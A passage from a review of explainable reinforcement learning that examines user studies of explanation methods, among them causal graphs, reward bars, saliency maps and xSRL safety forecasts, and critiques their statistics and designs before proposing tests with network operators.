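The analysis also showed that the rudder's response to the yaw rate (how fast the nose swings left or right) tended to make the swing worse. The yaw rate was slowly growing in the test. The reward did not include it, so training did not directly push the controller to limit it. The researchers left the controller as it was, but a designer could add a penalty for yaw.

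One of their conclusions does not follow from the SHAP values. They inferred that the controller held the sideways angle without using the target for that angle, because the target's SHAP value was exactly zero. But the target was 13 degrees throughout the test. SHAP measures the effect of an input differing from its values in a set of comparison states. The target never differed from those values, so it would have scored zero however much the controller depended on it. An experimenter would have to vary the target to find out whether the controller uses it.

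## Experiments with people who use the explanations

In the testbed studies, the researchers who built an explainer usually also interpreted its output. To find out whether the explanations help anyone else, researchers have to test them with other people, but few do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

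In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that user studies should measure what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it. They suggest tasks such as predicting an agent's next action, naming its goal, and identifying what would have to change for it to act differently. They also recommend a comparison group that receives no explanation, because people may do well by guessing.

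### Describing how an agent decides

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects on each map. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged.

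Participants predicted each of 14 decisions by the agent, then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the agent's Q-value for each of six reward components, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

The group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005, meaning a difference this large would occur in about one experiment in 200 if the explanations had no effect). The difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who didn't was also significant (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086).

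The reward bars also helped some people find a fault. The finished agent never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other choice, but its bars often showed large predicted losses from harming allies, even for attacks on enemies. It had learned these values during training, when it made random exploratory moves that sometimes hit allies. Eight people noticed the exaggerated predictions, and all eight had seen the reward bars. About half the participants saw the bars, so the probability that all eight would be from that group by chance is about 1 in 256, but Anderson and colleagues looked for 18 themes in the participants' descriptions and highlighted the most interesting ones. An explainer based on rollouts of the finished agent, such as CrystalBox, would probably have missed this fault because the agent no longer makes random moves.

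Every group in the study watched the same specially trained agent, and the researchers calculated the saliency maps from its separate Q-functions. Comparing saliency maps with reward bars therefore did not test a post-hoc method against one that requires a changed agent. To find out whether changing the agent is worthwhile, the researchers would have had to include an ordinary agent with reward bars from a post-hoc predictor.

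### Predicting the next action

Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three-quarters of the group with no explanation predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with no explanation did best. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group did better than guessing. No group's predictions improved over the session.

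Too much information may have been part of the problem. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions. Those given both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

Madumal and colleagues found a clearer benefit from explanations based on their causal graph of *StarCraft II*. They recruited 120 people online and divided them equally among four groups. Participants watched five clips of the agent playing, and those who received explanations could ask why it did or didn't take an action. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. In the table, "I don't know" counts as incorrect.

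| Explanation | Average correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
| Which variable the action was likely to increase | 4.5 |
| Causal graph | 5.5 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 5.1 |

The simpler causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the variable-based explanations (p = 0.034). The detailed causal explanations were not significantly better than either. People who asked more questions did not score higher, so the benefit doesn't seem to come just from spending longer on the explanations.

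*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that saliency maps did not help people predict Pacman's moves any more than plain screenshots did.

Predictions are easy to score in these games, but harder to score when there are many possible actions. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares data from Anderson and colleagues' game, in which a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, with data from a game with 144 possible actions. For a continuous controller such as Aurora, almost nobody would predict the exact sending rate, so the experimenter would have to decide how close a prediction must be to count as correct. An operator also doesn't usually need to predict the action after a stall, because the log already records which bitrate the controller chose.

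### Choosing the safer agent

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge simulated agents that try to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker replaces some of their actions with harmful ones. Some agents had no protection, and others used one of three safety methods.

xSRL trains two predictors for a finished agent, one for its future reward and one for its risk of breaking a safety rule. It adds their forecasts to a graph of the agent's typical states and actions. The predictors learn from recorded steps and don't need to read the agent's network. They resemble a version of CrystalBox with two components, so this study is also the nearest available test of whether such forecasts help people.

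The 270 participants saw the forecasts alone, the graph alone or both. They said what an unprotected agent and a protected agent would each probably do in a risky state, why, and whether each would reach the goal safely. They also judged which agent was safer. The last column averages the results for the three safety methods.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents | Chose the safer agent |
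|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts alone | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph alone | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60% | 77% | 81% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that xSRL was the most effective, but these figures mainly show the value of the graph. Adding the forecasts made no difference for unprotected agents. For protected agents, the gain was less than 4 percentage points, about as much as random variation would typically produce with 90 people per explanation. The published figures are also inconsistent. In the separate results for the three safety methods, the graph alone averages 64.5% on protected agents instead of 73.7%. If the lower figure is right, the forecasts added 13 points.

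The experiment had no group without an explanation. Everyone also watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded, so some people may have identified the safer agent from the videos alone.

### Recognising an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of these agents' decisions and asked them to choose each agent's goal from a list, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods.

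| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

The reward forecasts worked well for only one goal, losing a life. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign, and half of them did. For the other goals, people did about as well as guessing would. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

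The video did best, and it requires only recordings from training. It may have succeeded because people could watch the agent pursue its goal. If so, it would help an operator identify a controller's goal, but not why it made a particular decision. No group watched randomly chosen clips, so the experiment can't show whether selecting a similar situation helped.

Towers and colleagues point to two earlier studies with similar results. Septon and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two agents, and Huber and colleagues, who developed GANterfactual-RL, asked them which sources of reward mattered most to an agent. In both studies, people did poorly but felt confident.

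### Changing beliefs about a self-driving car

Kenny and colleagues tested explanations in a real car on closed sites, with an experienced safety driver who could see the probability of each concept on a screen. In the cyclist tests, the driver responded to the low "close to cyclist" reading by switching on self-driving at lower speeds, which was sensible because the planner had failed to account for the cyclist.

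In another situation, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed "close to another vehicle". After the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the reading for that concept fell and the car drove on. For this situation, the researchers had left the original planner unaltered and in control, and had run a concept classifier beside it to produce the explanation post hoc. The result of moving the car supports the explanation, although the move also changed the car's surroundings in other ways.

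The researchers then showed 120 people online videos of the pick-up zone, traffic cone and cyclist situations. One group saw the concept explanations, and the other read only that the car had learned from expert human drivers. Both groups rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement averaged 3.4 with the concept explanations and 5.5 without them, a large and statistically significant difference.

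A lower rating shows that people rejected the driver's belief, but not that they learned the real cause. The researchers removed a fourth situation after discovering that its explanation was wrong. The car had braked because the program that generates possible paths failed, not because of the stopped vehicle given in the explanation. This explanation also significantly changed people's ratings, so an incorrect explanation can do well on this measure. Asking people to predict how the car would behave in a new situation would have been a stricter test.

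### Preference, satisfaction and trust

Van der Waa and colleagues measured only preference. They showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations for their grid agent and asked which one better helped them understand its behaviour. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers acknowledge that explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial because the best move on such a simple grid was usually obvious.

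Contrastive explanations describe only the differences between the agent's choice and an alternative. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that people often preferred complete explanations, which were never worse than contrastive ones as long as the complete explanations were reasonably short. Leaving out what two options have in common therefore doesn't necessarily make an explanation easier to use.

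People's satisfaction with an explanation can also differ from how well they perform with it. In Madumal and colleagues' study, people rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the variable-based ones. They did not report understanding significantly more, even though they predicted the agent's actions better. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people felt that they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, but they identified far fewer goals with the descriptions.

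The causal explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need to interact more with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it isn't, a good explanation should reduce trust, so higher trust would not always mean the explanation worked.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) is a successor to these explanations that learns the causal graph from data instead of asking a person to draw it. In an exploratory study, experts found it useful for inspecting high-level strategies in a war game. Their opinion suggests they might be willing to use it, but the earlier studies give reason to check whether it improves their judgements. Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting opinions alongside test results, because a person who is confident and wrong may be worse off than someone who saw no explanation.

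### Human results and fidelity scores

A program that used Madumal and colleagues' causal equations predicted the *StarCraft II* agent's actions with about 95% accuracy. People who read explanations based on the same model predicted them correctly 68% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had no explanation. The program's accuracy isn't directly comparable with theirs, because the tests were different and the program had the exact value of every variable. Still, people who read an explanation may not get most of the information in an accurate model.

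In the xSRL study, one fidelity score conflicted with the human results. Under attack, the graph correctly predicted 43% of the unprotected agent's actions but only 32% to 34% of the protected agents' actions, yet people answered more questions correctly about the protected agents. The forecast errors were mixed.

| Safety method | People's correct answers with xSRL | Error in risk forecasts | Error in reward forecasts |
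|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 81% | 33% | 33% |
| RRL-MF | 79% | 48% | 27% |
| SQRL | 72% | 63% | 26% |

People did better for the safety methods with more accurate risk forecasts, but worse for those with more accurate reward forecasts. The questions were mostly about danger, which could explain the difference, but three methods are too few to establish a pattern.

When the self-driving study tested its classifier on recorded driving, almost none of the "close to cyclist" labels were correct. Yet the cyclist situation changed people's beliefs more than the other two situations did. The classifier's failure was useful here because it revealed that the planner handled cyclists badly.

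### From players to operators

The published evaluations of CrystalBox, Agua and SIA do not test whether operators can use the explanations. People filled in Agua's template for describing network states, but this tested the concept labels rather than the explanations.

Most participants in the user studies were students or people recruited online, and had only a few minutes of training. Network operators know their systems far more thoroughly and can check an explanation against other records, so they might do better. Madumal and colleagues found no relation between experience of *StarCraft II* and prediction scores, but experience of a game is a poor proxy for an engineer's knowledge of a network. The closest to a professional user was the safety driver in tests by Kenny and colleagues, who also interviewed four safety drivers and an engineer but did not report what they said.

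Operators also have far more decisions to consider. Anderson and colleagues' participants studied 14 decisions in a two-hour session, whereas a streaming controller makes that many in about a minute of video. An operator could examine only a few of the controller's decisions, and the experiments did not test whether people can choose the right ones.

Experimenters could test CrystalBox by showing streaming engineers recordings of stalls and asking whether a different bitrate would have prevented each one. One group would see CrystalBox's forecasts and another would see only the ordinary logs. The experimenters could check the answers by simulating both bitrates under the same network conditions, ideally correcting for the bitrate's effect on throughput. They could also record the engineers' confidence, to find out whether the forecasts increase it without improving accuracy.
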